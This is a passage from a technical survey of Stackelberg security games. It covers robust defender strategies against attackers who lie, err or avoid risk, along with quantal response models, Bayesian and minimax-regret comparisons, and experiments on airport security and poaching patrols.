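Against an honest attacker, the same adjustment would change the coverages from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.24. The attacker would then choose the second target and the defender would lose 0.76, more than the 0.5 it would have lost to the lie. A useful policy has to discourage lies without doing badly against honest attackers. The researchers propose a measure of a policy's quality and give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy by that measure. In their tests on random games, these policies gave the defender significantly better results than ignoring the deception.

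Gan and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on payoff intervals are immune to this manipulation, since the defender never asks the attacker anything, but they produce weaker strategies. A defender can also combine the two approaches by learning from attacks but accepting only payoffs within the expert's bounds. If the expert is sure that B is worth at least as much to the attacker as A, the attacker with rewards of 2 and 8 can't pose as one who prefers A. This attacker can at most imitate equal rewards, which moves the coverage of A to 0.5. The defender then loses 2.5 per attack instead of 3.33.

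## When the attacker does not choose the best target

Every method so far assumes that the attacker sees the coverages correctly and strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. Payoff intervals account for the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's payoffs, but not for the attacker's mistakes. A real attacker may watch an airport for too short a time, miss an officer on patrol or find it hard to compare eight terminals.

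In the two-target example, a defender who covers A with probability 0.6 loses 4 on average if the attacker strikes A and 3 if the attacker strikes B. An attacker with rewards of 2 at A and 8 at B expects 0.8 from A and 4.8 from B. If this attacker strikes A, the second-best target, one time in five, the defender's average loss rises from 3 to 3.2. The worst-case limit of 4 still holds, because the average loss is at most 4 whichever target is attacked.

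The regret guarantee of 2 is less secure. An informed defender who expected a best response would set *x* = 0.2 and expect to lose 1. Compared with that, a defender at 0.6 has a shortfall of 3 if the attacker mistakenly attacks A, which is more than the guaranteed 2. But the informed defender would lose 8 from the same mistake. If the attacker made this mistake one time in five, the informed defender would lose 2.4 on average, and the regret at 0.6 would be only 0.8.

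Mistakes matter more when the defence relies on keeping the attacker away from a target. With bounds of 4 and 6 on both rewards, *x* = 0.61 gives a loss of 3.05 if the attacker chooses the best target, because A is never the best choice. An attacker with rewards of 6 at A and 4 at B expects 2.34 from A and 2.44 from B. Choosing A by mistake reduces this attacker's expected reward by only 0.1 but raises the defender's loss to 3.9.

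### A margin for mistakes

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) let the attacker strike any target whose expected payoff is within a margin ε of the best. The defender prepares for whichever of these choices does the most harm.

Suppose the defender knows that both rewards are 5. The attacker gives up 5*x* − 5(1 − *x*) = 10*x* − 5 by striking A instead of B, so the defender needs a coverage of 0.5 + ε/10 on A to put it outside a margin of ε. A margin of 1 gives *x* = 0.6 and a loss of 3, compared with 2.5 for a defender who assumes the attacker chooses perfectly. At a margin of 1.67, the coverage is 2/3, and the defender might as well use the maximin strategy, which needs no assumption about mistakes.

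Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, note that this model is a special case of payoff intervals. If *U* is the attacker's expected payoff at some target and *U** is the highest at any target, the target is within the margin when *U* ≥ *U** − ε. This is the same as

*U* + ε/2 ≥ *U** − ε/2,

which is the test for the potential attack set when every payoff has an interval reaching ε/2 either side of its estimate. With a margin of 1, a defender who estimates both rewards at 5 can give each reward an interval of 4.5 to 5.5 and each penalty an interval of −0.5 to 0.5, then run the fast algorithm for intervals. If the payoffs already have intervals, widening each by ε/2 at both ends covers the mistakes as well.

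Pita, Jain and colleagues also allowed for attackers who have seen little of the defence and tend to start by assuming that all the defender's options are equally likely. They tested six ways of choosing a strategy on 218 people, who played 2,960 games based on the security of Los Angeles International Airport. The strategy that combined the margin with this bias earned the defender significantly more than the existing methods. In some conditions, the strategy that was optimal against a perfect attacker did worse than the simple baselines of maximin and an even split of the guards' time.

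### The robust Stackelberg equilibrium

The margin model does not depend on why the attacker chose badly. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study it for general payoff tables. For a leader strategy *x*, they count as possible every follower response *j* with

*u*_f(*x*, *j*) > max over *j*′ of *u*_f(*x*, *j*′) − δ,

where *u*_f is the follower's expected payoff. The *δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader strategy with the highest payoff when the follower picks the worst possible response for the leader, together with that response.

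The strict inequality in the definition guarantees that a best strategy exists, much as favourable tie-breaking does in the standard model. With known rewards of 5 and δ = 1, the defender can use exactly 0.6, because attacking A then gives the attacker exactly 1 less than attacking the best target, and the definition excludes A.

The researchers also bound how much the leader loses by using this protection. Let Δ be the largest margin such that, for every follower response, the leader has a strategy that makes that response the follower's best by at least Δ. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the standard solution. The proof mixes the standard strategy, with weight 1 − δ/Δ, and the strategy that makes the desired response best by Δ, with weight δ/Δ. In the two-target example, always guarding A makes B better for the attacker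 by 5. For δ = 1, the mixture gives weight 0.8 to *x* = 0.5 and 0.2 to *x* = 1, so *x* = 0.6, which is the best strategy in this example. However large δ becomes, the leader never does worse than the maximin payoff.

The equilibrium is hard to compute in general. For any fixed δ, finding a strategy within 1/(2*n*) of the best is NP-hard, where *n* is the number of follower responses, although the problem is easy with a perfect follower. The exact method has to consider every possible set of responses, and there can be 2ⁿ of them. An approximate method takes time that grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Security games with interchangeable guards avoid this difficulty because their margin reduces to payoff intervals.

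### Errors in observing or carrying out the plan

The attacker may also respond optimally to the wrong coverages. In *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, Yin, Jain and colleagues assume a limit on two errors at each target. The guards may deliver a different coverage from the one planned, for instance if the police call a dog team away to inspect cargo. The attacker may also misperceive the coverage that the guards deliver, for instance by mistaking a passing car for a patrol.

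Their example has one guard and two targets. The attacker gains 1 by striking an unguarded target and loses 1 by striking a guarded one. The defender gets 10 if the first target is struck while guarded and 0 if it is struck unguarded. For the second target, these payoffs are 0 and −10. The standard strategy covers each target half the time, which leaves the attacker indifferent. The defender's expected payoff is 5 if the attacker then strikes the first target, as the standard model assumes. But the slightest misperception can send the attacker to the second target, where the expected payoff is −5. If the attacker can misjudge each coverage by up to 0.1, the best strategy covers the first target just under 0.4 of the time and the second just over 0.6, which guarantees the defender about 4. If the attacker can misjudge the coverages by any amount, the best strategy is again maximin.

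Unlike a misjudgement by the attacker, an error in execution increases the defender's loss even when it doesn't change the attacker's choice. In our example with known rewards of 5, a coverage just above 0.6 withstands misjudgements of up to 0.1 at each target, because the attacker can at worst believe that the coverages are almost equal. The loss stays at about 3. If the guards fall short of the plan by up to 0.1, the attacker still prefers B, but the coverage there may be only 0.3, which would raise the loss to 3.5.

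### Attackers who avoid risk

An attacker can also deliberately choose a target that does not have the highest expected payoff. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites research suggesting that terrorist groups, including Al Qaeda, avoid risk because their resources are limited. Such a group prefers a smaller, more likely gain over a larger, less likely one, even if both have the same expected payoff.

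Suppose an attacker would gain 8 from target A and 2 from target B, and the defender covers A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. A risk-neutral attacker expects 2 from A and 1.5 from B, so it attacks A, and the defender's expected loss is 2.5. If the attacker's satisfaction instead grows with the square root of the reward, its expected satisfaction is 0.71 from A and 1.06 from B, so it attacks B, and the defender's expected loss is 3.75.

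Qian and colleagues assume that the defender knows the payoffs but not how risk-averse the attacker is. Their defence allows for any function from payoffs to satisfaction in which more is better, each extra unit adds no more satisfaction than the last, and a payoff of zero gives zero satisfaction. In our example, intervals of 2 to 8 already cover all these attackers, because they allow every ratio between two rewards from a quarter to four. Under any such function, a reward of 8 is worth more than a reward of 2 but at most four times as much.

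When the defender knows more, however, intervals discard some of that information, because they treat each payoff separately even though the attacker's attitude to risk affects them all. Suppose the attacker's reward and penalty are 1 and −2 at one target and 2 and −1 at another, and each target is covered with probability 0.5. Every attacker who prefers more to less strikes the second target, because its payoff is higher whether or not a guard is there. But a model that lets each payoff vary by 1 treats an attack on either target as possible.

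In simulated games, the strategy of Qian and colleagues guaranteed the defender more than interval strategies did, even with the best interval width the researchers found between 1 and 20. All the simulated attackers fitted the model, so the comparison shows how much the defender loses by ignoring the link between payoffs, but it doesn't test how real attackers feel about risk. The method took about two minutes for 50 targets. In a zero-sum game the defender can ignore risk aversion, because the possible attackers include a risk-neutral one, who strikes where the defender loses most, and the maximin strategy is already the best reply.

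### Losing no more than the attacker gives up

With a fixed margin, the defender's loss can jump when the attacker gives up slightly more than the margin allows. With known rewards of 5 and a margin of 0.5, the defender sets *x* = 0.55 and expects to lose 2.75 at B. An attacker willing to give up slightly more than 0.5 strikes A, and the defender loses 4.5.

MATCH, an algorithm that Pita, John and colleagues introduce in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaces the edge with a slope. The defender still assumes that the attacker will make the best choice, but limits the damage from any other choice in proportion to what that choice costs the attacker:

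(defender's payoff from the best choice) − (defender's payoff from the other choice) ≤ β × (attacker's sacrifice).

With β = 1, the defender never loses more from an attacker's mistake than the attacker does. A very large β gives the standard solution, and β = 0 gives the maximin guarantee. In the two-target example with known rewards of 5, the coverage is *x* = (2 + β)/(3 + 2β).

| Strategy | Coverage of A | Loss if the attacker strikes B, the best choice | Loss if the attacker strikes A | Attacker's sacrifice in striking A |
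|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard solution | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Margin of 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| MATCH, β = 2 | 0.571 | 2.86 | 4.29 | 0.71 |
| MATCH, β = 1, or a margin of 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| MATCH, β = 0.5 | 0.625 | 3.13 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Maximin | 0.667 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

Pita, John and colleagues set β to 1 throughout and left the question of how to choose it for later work.

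### Fitting a model of the mistakes

A defender with data on attackers' choices can instead estimate how often they make each mistake. The usual model is *quantal response*, in which the attacker strikes target *t* with probability

*q*_t = exp(λ*U*_t) / sum over all targets *s* of exp(λ*U*_s),

where *U*_t is the attacker's expected payoff at *t*. If λ is 0, the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. An earlier experiment with human players gave an estimate of λ = 0.76. With that value, an attacker with rewards of 5 who faces *x* = 0.6 strikes A 32% of the time, and the defender's average loss is 3.32. The defender would do best against this attacker at about *x* = 0.63.

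Pita, John and colleagues compared MATCH with the best strategy against a quantal response attacker. They recruited 363 people online, who played 8,823 games in 104 settings with different payoffs. Each player chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards, after seeing all the payoffs and the coverage of every gate. MATCH earned the defender significantly more in 44 settings and significantly less in 6, and the other 54 showed no significant difference. (The paper's own summary counts only 42 wins, because it leaves out two from the first four settings.)

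A statistical test rejected the quantal response model's predictions of the players' choices in 83 of the 100 main settings. The researchers then took 15 of the settings that MATCH had won and fitted a new λ to each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value from one setting is a poor guide to another. MATCH still did significantly better in 8 of the 15 and no worse in the rest, but choosing only settings that MATCH had already won biased this comparison in its favour.

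Nguyen, Yang and colleagues replied in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* with a better model of the players. They kept the quantal response formula but replaced the expected payoff with a simple score,

*w*₁ × coverage + *w*₂ × reward + *w*₃ × penalty,

on the theory that people weigh up what they see instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs. They call this *subjective utility quantal response*. From ten earlier games they estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. An extra 0.1 of coverage therefore puts players off as much as a cut of about 2.7 in the reward. Under this model, the attacker who faces *x* = 0.6 with rewards of 5 strikes A only 12% of the time. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51 of the 100 settings. Those of ordinary quantal response passed in 8 by the same researchers' count, and in 17 by that of Pita, John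 and colleagues.

The table shows how the best strategy against the new model fared in 22 games, counting only statistically significant differences.

| Players | Opposing strategy | New model better | No significant difference | Opposing strategy better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH, β = 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH using the new score, with a tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
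| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH, β = 1 | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | MATCH, β = 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The second row matters most for choosing between the approaches. When MATCH measures the attacker's sacrifice with the new score, most of the difference disappears. The improvement came mainly from knowing how people judge targets, which a robust method can also use.

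The experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They made fewer mistakes than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but they were still far from perfect. The strategy designed for a perfect attacker earned less than the new model's strategy in all 22 games, and significantly less in 19. However, the experts played for small stakes with every coverage shown on the screen, which is very different from planning a real attack.

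### What poachers did in Uganda

Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues tested such models on the 2,352 real attacks that rangers recorded in Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012. They fitted the models to 80% of the attacks and used the rest to test how well each model predicted which of the park's 2,423 cells poachers would strike. They repeated this for ten random splits.

The measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen cell with an attack above a randomly chosen cell without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Quantal response scored 0.67. The subjective version, which had done well in the laboratory, also scored 0.67 with the same three kinds of information. Its score rose to 0.73 when it included the distance from the park's entry points, which added something new about the poachers.

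The perfectly rational model predicted very poorly. The margin model also did worse than the fitted models, even with the best of the eight margins the researchers tried. The rational model's failure doesn't prove that individual poachers choose badly. The model predicts that every poacher will go to the same best cell, but poachers who start from different villages or want different animals would spread out even if each one chose perfectly. Rangers planning patrols may not need to know whether poachers choose badly or just differ from one another, as long as the model predicts where the snares will be. They would need to know if they wanted to predict how poachers will react to a patrol unlike any in the data.

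### Minimax regret with a fitted model

Rangers may know how poachers choose and still not know how many animals each cell holds. Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues combine the fitted model with payoff intervals. The defender's expected payoff becomes an average over all the targets that the attacker might strike,

*F*(*x*, *u*) = sum over *t* of *q*_t(*x*, *u*) × (defender's expected payoff at *t*),

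and the *behavioural regret* of *x* is the highest *F* that any strategy could achieve against *u*, minus *F*(*x*, *u*). The defender then minimises the largest regret over the intervals, as before.

Their example is a zero-sum game with one guard. The weights are −10 for coverage, 2 for the reward and 0.2 for the penalty.

| | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty | Minimax-regret coverage | Most damaging reward and penalty | Best coverage against those payoffs |
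|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 2 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 0.35 | 3 and 0 | 0.48 |
| Target 2 | 5 to 7 | −10 to −9 | 0.65 | 5 and −10 | 0.52 |

Against the most damaging payoffs, the minimax-regret strategy earns −0.14 and the best strategy for those payoffs earns 2.06, so the maximum regret is 2.20. The minimax-regret strategy guards target 2 heavily, which drives the attacker to target 1 about 73% of the time. The defender would prefer attacks on target 2, where catching the attacker is worth 10. Moving some of the guard's time to target 1 sends 83% of the attacks to target 2.

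The algorithm, ARROW, builds up a list of damaging payoffs by local search, as MIRAGE does, so its maximum regrets are also only estimates. Averaging over targets makes the problem harder, so ARROW approximates the curved functions with short straight segments when it looks for the best strategy against the listed payoffs. It took about 20 minutes on a game with 200 targets.

On ten random sets of 50 cells from the park, with intervals 5 or 10 wide on the animal density, ARROW's patrols had a much lower maximum regret than the rangers' real ones. The researchers calculated both regrets with the same model of poachers that ARROW was optimised against, so the comparison favours ARROW. The result supports using ARROW if that model is accurate, but the model scored 0.73, so some of its predictions are wrong.

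### Covering several uncertainties at once

Protecting against one kind of error leaves the defender less room to protect against another. In the two-target example with bounds of 4 and 6 on both rewards, the defender can guarantee a loss of 3 by setting *x* just above 0.6. If the attacker may also misjudge each coverage by up to 0.04, keeping the attacker away from A takes a coverage of 0.64, and the guaranteed loss rises to 3.2. Allowing for an attacker who may choose a target whose expected payoff is up to 0.4 below the best has the same effect. Protecting against both raises the coverage to 0.68 and the loss to 3.4, which is worse than the 3.33 that the maximin strategy guarantees. A defender who protects against both therefore gains nothing from knowing the bounds on the attacker's payoffs.

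Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe extended the fast algorithm for intervals to handle errors in observation and execution as well. To limit the loss at a target, the defender adds the largest possible execution error to the coverage that the target would otherwise need. To make a target unattractive, the defender adds the largest possible observation error as well. The extension takes very little extra time, and games with 320 targets took 0.05 seconds on average. With 80 targets, the average guaranteed payoff was −2.06, compared with about −2.8 for methods that allowed only for uncertainty about payoffs or only for errors in coverage.

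A robust defence can also allow for an attacker whose mistakes follow no particular formula. A *monotonic* attacker may strike any target, but is never more likely to strike a worse target than a better one. Ordinary quantal response attackers fit this description, so the defender doesn't need to estimate λ. The description may not fit attackers who follow the subjective version of quantal response. When A's coverage is 0.7, A is worth 2.4 and B 1.4 to an attacker with rewards of 8 and 2, but the weights fitted to the online workers predict an attack on B 85% of the time.

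When payoffs, coverages and choices are all uncertain, the program needs many yes-or-no variables and took 85 seconds to solve for nine targets. In games with six targets, payoffs between −10 and 10 and small errors of each kind, the combined program guaranteed the defender 0.19 on average. The interval method guaranteed −0.06, the method for errors in coverage −0.26 and the method for monotonic attackers alone −0.97, although the researchers had tuned the first two to do as well as possible. The combined program was certain to score highest because it maximises the guarantee that the test measures, but the gaps show how much a defender can lose by guarding against the wrong kind of uncertainty.

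To choose which uncertainties to cover, the defender can start by comparing the interval strategy's guarantee with that of the maximin strategy, which allows for an attack on any target. The difference is the most the defender can gain from any assumption about the attacker's choice. In the two-target example, it is zero with bounds of 2 and 8, and 0.33 with bounds of 4 and 6. If the difference is small, the defender should use maximin, since no mistake, misperception or attitude to risk on the attacker's part can push the average loss above the guaranteed limit. Only errors in carrying out the strategy, or in the defender's estimates of their own losses, can do that.

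If the difference is large, the defender can list the targets that the strategy relies on the attacker avoiding and calculate how much payoff the attacker would lose by striking each one. A valuable target is a much more urgent problem if the attacker would lose 0.1 by striking it than if the attacker would lose 3. Errors that could plausibly close the smaller gap are worth covering even if doing so weakens the guarantee, and the defender can ignore errors that could not.

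## Comparing with a Bayesian strategy when the prior may be wrong

If the defender knows the right probabilities for the attacker's payoffs, the Bayesian strategy does at least as well on average as any robust strategy. Whether a robust strategy is worth the possible loss in average payoff depends on how wrong the probabilities might be and how much the defender would lose by relying on them.

### The Bayesian problem in full

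A prior can come from the defender's own beliefs or from watching a population of attackers, as *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out. Either way, the defender ends up with a probability *p*(*u*) for each attacker type *u*. If *j*(*x*, *u*) is the target that type *u* strikes when the coverages are *x*, the Bayesian strategy achieves

max over *x* of sum over *u* of *p*(*u*) × (defender's expected payoff at target *j*(*x*, *u*)).

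If the defender knew which target each attacker type would strike, finding the best coverages would be a linear program, but the targets depend on the coverages. The simplest exact method is therefore to go through every way of assigning one target to each type, find the best coverages for which each type strikes its assigned target, and keep the best result.

Suppose the two-target example has two types of attacker. A-seekers make up a share *p* of attackers and have rewards of 8 at A and 2 at B. B-seekers make up the rest and have rewards of 2 at A and 8 at B.

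| A-seekers strike | B-seekers strike | Coverages of A that lead to this | Best coverage | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | −8 |
| A | B | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 if *p* is above 1/3, 0.2 if below | 2*p* − 4 at 0.8, −1 − 7*p* at 0.2 |
| B | B | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 | −4 |
| B | A | none | | |

The best value of *x* is always in the second row. When *x* is between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected payoff is (15*p* − 5)*x* − 10*p*, which rises with *x* if *p* is above one third and falls if *p* is below one third.

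With five targets and 50 types there are about 9 × 10³⁴ combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment against a finite list of follower types is NP-hard in general, so researchers have concentrated on skipping as many combinations as possible.

DOBSS, the solver behind the ARMOR system at Los Angeles airport, puts all the combinations into one mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each type and action. It could handle roughly ten types with five actions per player. Jain, Kiekintveld and Tambe (2011), in *Quality-bounded Solutions for Finite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, introduced HBGS, which solves smaller games with fewer types and uses the results to rule out combinations in the full game. Approximate versions were faster still and gave up only 1–2% in quality. (They also mention that the algorithm then scheduling air marshals was not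 Bayesian, so having a model that allows several attacker types doesn't mean that an agency uses them.)

Yin and Tambe (2012), in *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, went much further with an algorithm called HUNTER. It assigns a target to one attacker type at a time and calculates an upper limit on what the defender could earn however the remaining types behave. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the search has already found the strategy *x* = 0.2, which earns −2.4. For A-seekers to strike B, the coverage of A must be at least 0.8, and the defender can then earn at most −4. Because this is worse than −2.4, the search can drop that branch without considering the B-seekers.

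In random games with five actions per player, HUNTER solved problems with 50 types in 18 seconds on average, while DOBSS and HBGS could not solve them in an hour. With 200 types, HUNTER took about 19 minutes and examined about 5,300 partial assignments, whereas there are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ complete ones. These problems are hard in the worst case but manageable at moderate size, so a defender facing a few dozen attacker types has no computational reason to avoid a Bayesian strategy.

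### Sampling from a continuous prior

If an expert estimates a reward as "around 5, give or take 2", infinitely many attacker types fit that estimate. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe (2011), in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, give each attacker payoff its own continuous distribution. The defender then needs the probability that each target will be the attacker's best choice. Kiekintveld et al. derive a formula for this probability, but it has no direct solution, so they estimate the probabilities numerically.

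In the two-target example, suppose both rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 2 and 8. With *x* = 0.6, the attacker strikes A if the reward there is more than 1.5 times the reward at B, which happens 23% of the time. The expected loss is 0.23 × 4 + 0.77 × 3 = 3.23. The best *x* is about 0.61, and it improves on the maximin loss of 3.33 by only 0.10. The point-estimate strategy, *x* = 0.5, loses 3.75 because the attacker strikes A half the time.

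With more targets, the defender can draw thousands of attackers at random from the prior and count how many strike each target. Greedy Monte Carlo, the best of the methods that Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe tested, starts with no coverage and repeatedly adds a small amount wherever it raises the defender's expected payoff most. For each sampled attacker, the algorithm records the best target, the second-best target and the extra coverage that would make the attacker switch, so it can update the estimate very quickly after each step. The method is not guaranteed to find the best strategy, and the researchers had to adjust it to stop it getting stuck.

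For each level of uncertainty, the tests used 100 random games with five targets and one guard. Greedy Monte Carlo and three other approximate methods nearly always scored within 0.05 of one another on payoffs of around 4. The point-estimate strategy was often worse than covering every target equally. An exact solver given sampled attackers did only somewhat better, because it could handle at most seven of them. Seven attackers are evidently too few to represent a continuous prior, even when the solver finds the best possible response to them.

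### When the prior is wrong

Suppose the defender believes that 20% of attackers are A-seekers and covers A with probability 0.2. For different true shares of A-seekers, the table compares the defender's payoff from this strategy with the payoffs from the minimax-regret strategy, the maximin strategy and the strategy for a prior of 80%.

| True share of A-seekers | Bayesian, prior 0.2 (*x* = 0.2) | Bayesian, prior 0.8 (*x* = 0.8) | Minimax regret (*x* = 0.6) | Maximin (*x* = 2/3) |
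|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −3.33 |
| 0.2 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −3.33 |
| 1/3 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 | −3.33 |
| 0.8 | −6.6 | −2.4 | −3.8 | −3.33 |

If the prior of 0.2 is right, the Bayesian strategy beats maximin by 0.93 per attack. If the true share is 0.8, the Bayesian strategy loses almost twice as much as maximin. Minimax regret falls between the two in both cases.

Wrongly expecting B-seekers is a much worse mistake than wrongly expecting A-seekers. The right prior would give the defender −2.4 in either case, but the first mistake gives −6.6 and the second gives −3.6. That second payoff is only 0.27 worse than maximin. Covering A too much exposes the less valuable target, so a defender who doubts the prior should worry mainly that it includes too few A-seekers.

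The size of the error in the prior matters less than whether the prior and the true share are on opposite sides of 1/3. Priors of 0.2 and 0.01 both produce the best possible strategy for any true share below 1/3. A prior of 0.32 when the true share is 0.35 is a tiny error that leads to the wrong strategy, but the loss is also tiny, at about 0.15 per attack. Losses become large when the prior and the true share are on opposite sides of 1/3 and far apart.

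At a share of exactly one third, every coverage from 0.2 to 0.8 earns −3.33. This is the *least favourable prior*, under which a defender who knows the prior does worst. No prior over attackers within the intervals can be worse, because the maximin strategy earns at least −3.33 against every such attacker and so at least that much on average. Under the least favourable prior it earns exactly −3.33, so it is one of the Bayesian strategies for that prior. A defender who chooses the maximin strategy does not need to know the share, but earns 0.93 less than one who does if the true share is 0.2.

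The two values can differ in other games. Suppose a leader gets 1 if the follower plays a certain action and 0 otherwise. One type of follower plays it only if the leader's probability *x* is at most 0.4, and another type only if *x* is at least 0.6. No value of *x* works against both types, so the leader's guaranteed payoff is 0. But under any prior, the leader can choose an *x* that suits the more likely type and get an expected payoff of at least 0.5. The maximin value in this game is therefore lower than the Bayesian value under even the worst prior.

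A committed Bayesian would include doubt about the prior in the prior itself. Suppose the defender thinks the true share is probably 0.2, but gives a probability *w* to its being 0.8. Expected payoffs depend only on the average share, 0.2 + 0.6*w*, which reaches the point of indifference, one third, when *w* is 22%. If *w* is larger, the defender should switch to *x* = 0.8. Maximin is never the right choice except at the exact point of indifference. This is a good argument if the defender can say how likely the prior is to be wrong, but an expert who can't justify an estimate of 20% over one of 40% is unlikely to do better at estimating the probability of having made a mistake.

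Data can help, because at any coverage strictly between 0.2 and 0.8 the defender can tell an attacker's type from the target struck. If the true share of A-seekers is 0.2, there is a 12% chance that they make more than a third of the first ten attacks, which would lead the defender to choose 0.8 by mistake. After 30 attacks the chance is under 3%. Bollini and colleagues' algorithm for learning the types' probabilities similarly keeps the error in the estimated payoff proportional to the error in the estimated probabilities. Thirty attacks is a small number for a wildlife park, but an airport could not collect that much data.

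### What the tests of interval strategies measured

The interval algorithm is so much faster than a Bayesian solver that it is worth using even when the defender has a prior. Kiekintveld and colleagues turned each payoff distribution into an interval, solved for the maximin strategy, and measured its payoff against attackers drawn from the original distributions. They generated 300 random games for each of three classes: uniform distributions, Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation for every payoff, and Gaussian distributions whose standard deviations varied.

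In games with 15 targets and three guards, the interval strategy did best under uniform distributions, ahead of greedy Monte Carlo. Under Gaussian distributions it did slightly worse than greedy Monte Carlo, and the gap was larger when uncertainty was high. The pattern was similar in larger games, where the interval algorithm was by far the fastest. The point-estimate strategy did badly throughout.

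The interval method considers only the worst case, yet it can beat greedy Monte Carlo, which uses the whole distribution. This is possible because both methods only approximate the true Bayesian strategy, which by definition can't lose such a comparison. Under uniform distributions, the interval method happened to come closer.

These results provide little evidence about robustness, because the researchers tested each strategy against attackers drawn from the same distributions that the algorithms had received, so the prior was always correct. They also used those attackers to choose which interval width to report for each setting, and an analyst can choose a width that way only by trusting the prior enough to test strategies against it.

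In the two-target example, choosing the interval's width by its test score favours a strategy whose guarantee fails. With both rewards uniform between 2 and 8, the standard deviation is 1.73. The narrowest interval in the tests extends 0.6 standard deviations either side of the mean, which here gives a range of 3.96 to 6.04. The maximin strategy for that range is *x* = 0.604, almost exactly the Bayesian strategy, and its expected loss is 3.23. It guarantees a loss of at most 3.02 if the attacker's rewards lie within the range, because no such attacker would strike A. But 22% of the attackers in the prior do strike A, and each of them costs the defender 3.96. If the interval extends 1 or more standard deviations either side of the mean, the method returns the maximin strategy for the full range, *x* = 2/3, whose guarantee holds but whose test score is slightly worse.

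Yin and Tambe ran a comparison with the opposite result. In their games, the uncertainty came from guards who deviate from the plan and attackers who misperceive it, with errors of up to 0.1 at each target. They gave their Bayesian method, HUNTER, samples from the distribution of errors. They compared it with two robust methods, the margin method of Pita, Jain and colleagues and the risk-averse method of Yin, Jain and colleagues, each with the best of 20 parameter settings. With 100 samples, HUNTER did better than both in all 30 random games. The average gains were 0.9 and 0.8, on payoffs that averaged about −5. HUNTER also had an advantage because it was run 20 times and only its best result was kept. But the distribution was again correct, and theory predicts that a Bayesian method will do better in that case.

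### A test with the wrong payoffs

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* includes a test in which the leader's information is wrong. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm used a search game in which two patrols try to catch an intruder on the way to one of three goals. The leader gets 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the chance of catching the intruder. They computed patrol plans from the stated values of the goals (5, 10 and 3), using intervals of various widths. Then they changed the three values in up to 1,000 different ways, let the intruder respond optimally to the patrols, and recorded the worst result for the leader.

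| Width of the intervals | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff the leader expected | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.758 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Worst payoff, changes of up to 1 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Worst payoff, changes of up to 2 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Worst payoff, changes of up to 3 | 0.474 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

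Without intervals, the leader expected to catch the intruder 84% of the time, but errors of at most 1 could reduce that to 47%. With intervals of width 4, the leader gave up at most 0.175 of the expected payoff and was guaranteed 0.667 for every change tested.

A width of 2 did worse than no interval once the errors exceeded 1. An interval of width 2 allows an error of 1 in either direction, and the guaranteed 0.688 held only for errors up to that size. With larger errors, the leader got 0.417, having given up payoff to protect against smaller ones. Robustness to small errors therefore doesn't always bring partial robustness to larger ones. A width of 40 is safe but lowers the leader's payoff considerably, like the very wide intervals that make a maximin defender ignore the attacker.

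The test compared the robust strategy with one based on a point estimate, which is the easiest baseline for it to beat. A Bayesian leader who gave some probability to other values of the goals would probably have hedged too. The test also covers a single game, and the researchers report only the worst result of each set of changes, so it doesn't show how the strategies compare on average.

### Distributionally robust strategies

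Between a single prior and no prior at all, a defender can specify a set of priors *D*. The distributionally robust strategy then achieves

max over *x* of min over *p* in *D* of sum over *u* of *p*(*u*) × *v*(*x*, *u*).

Ananthanarayanan and Kroer applied this criterion to choosing a commitment. It gives the Bayesian strategy if *D* contains a single prior, and the maximin strategy if *D* contains every prior that puts all its weight on one attacker. A well-chosen *D* might give a strategy between the two.

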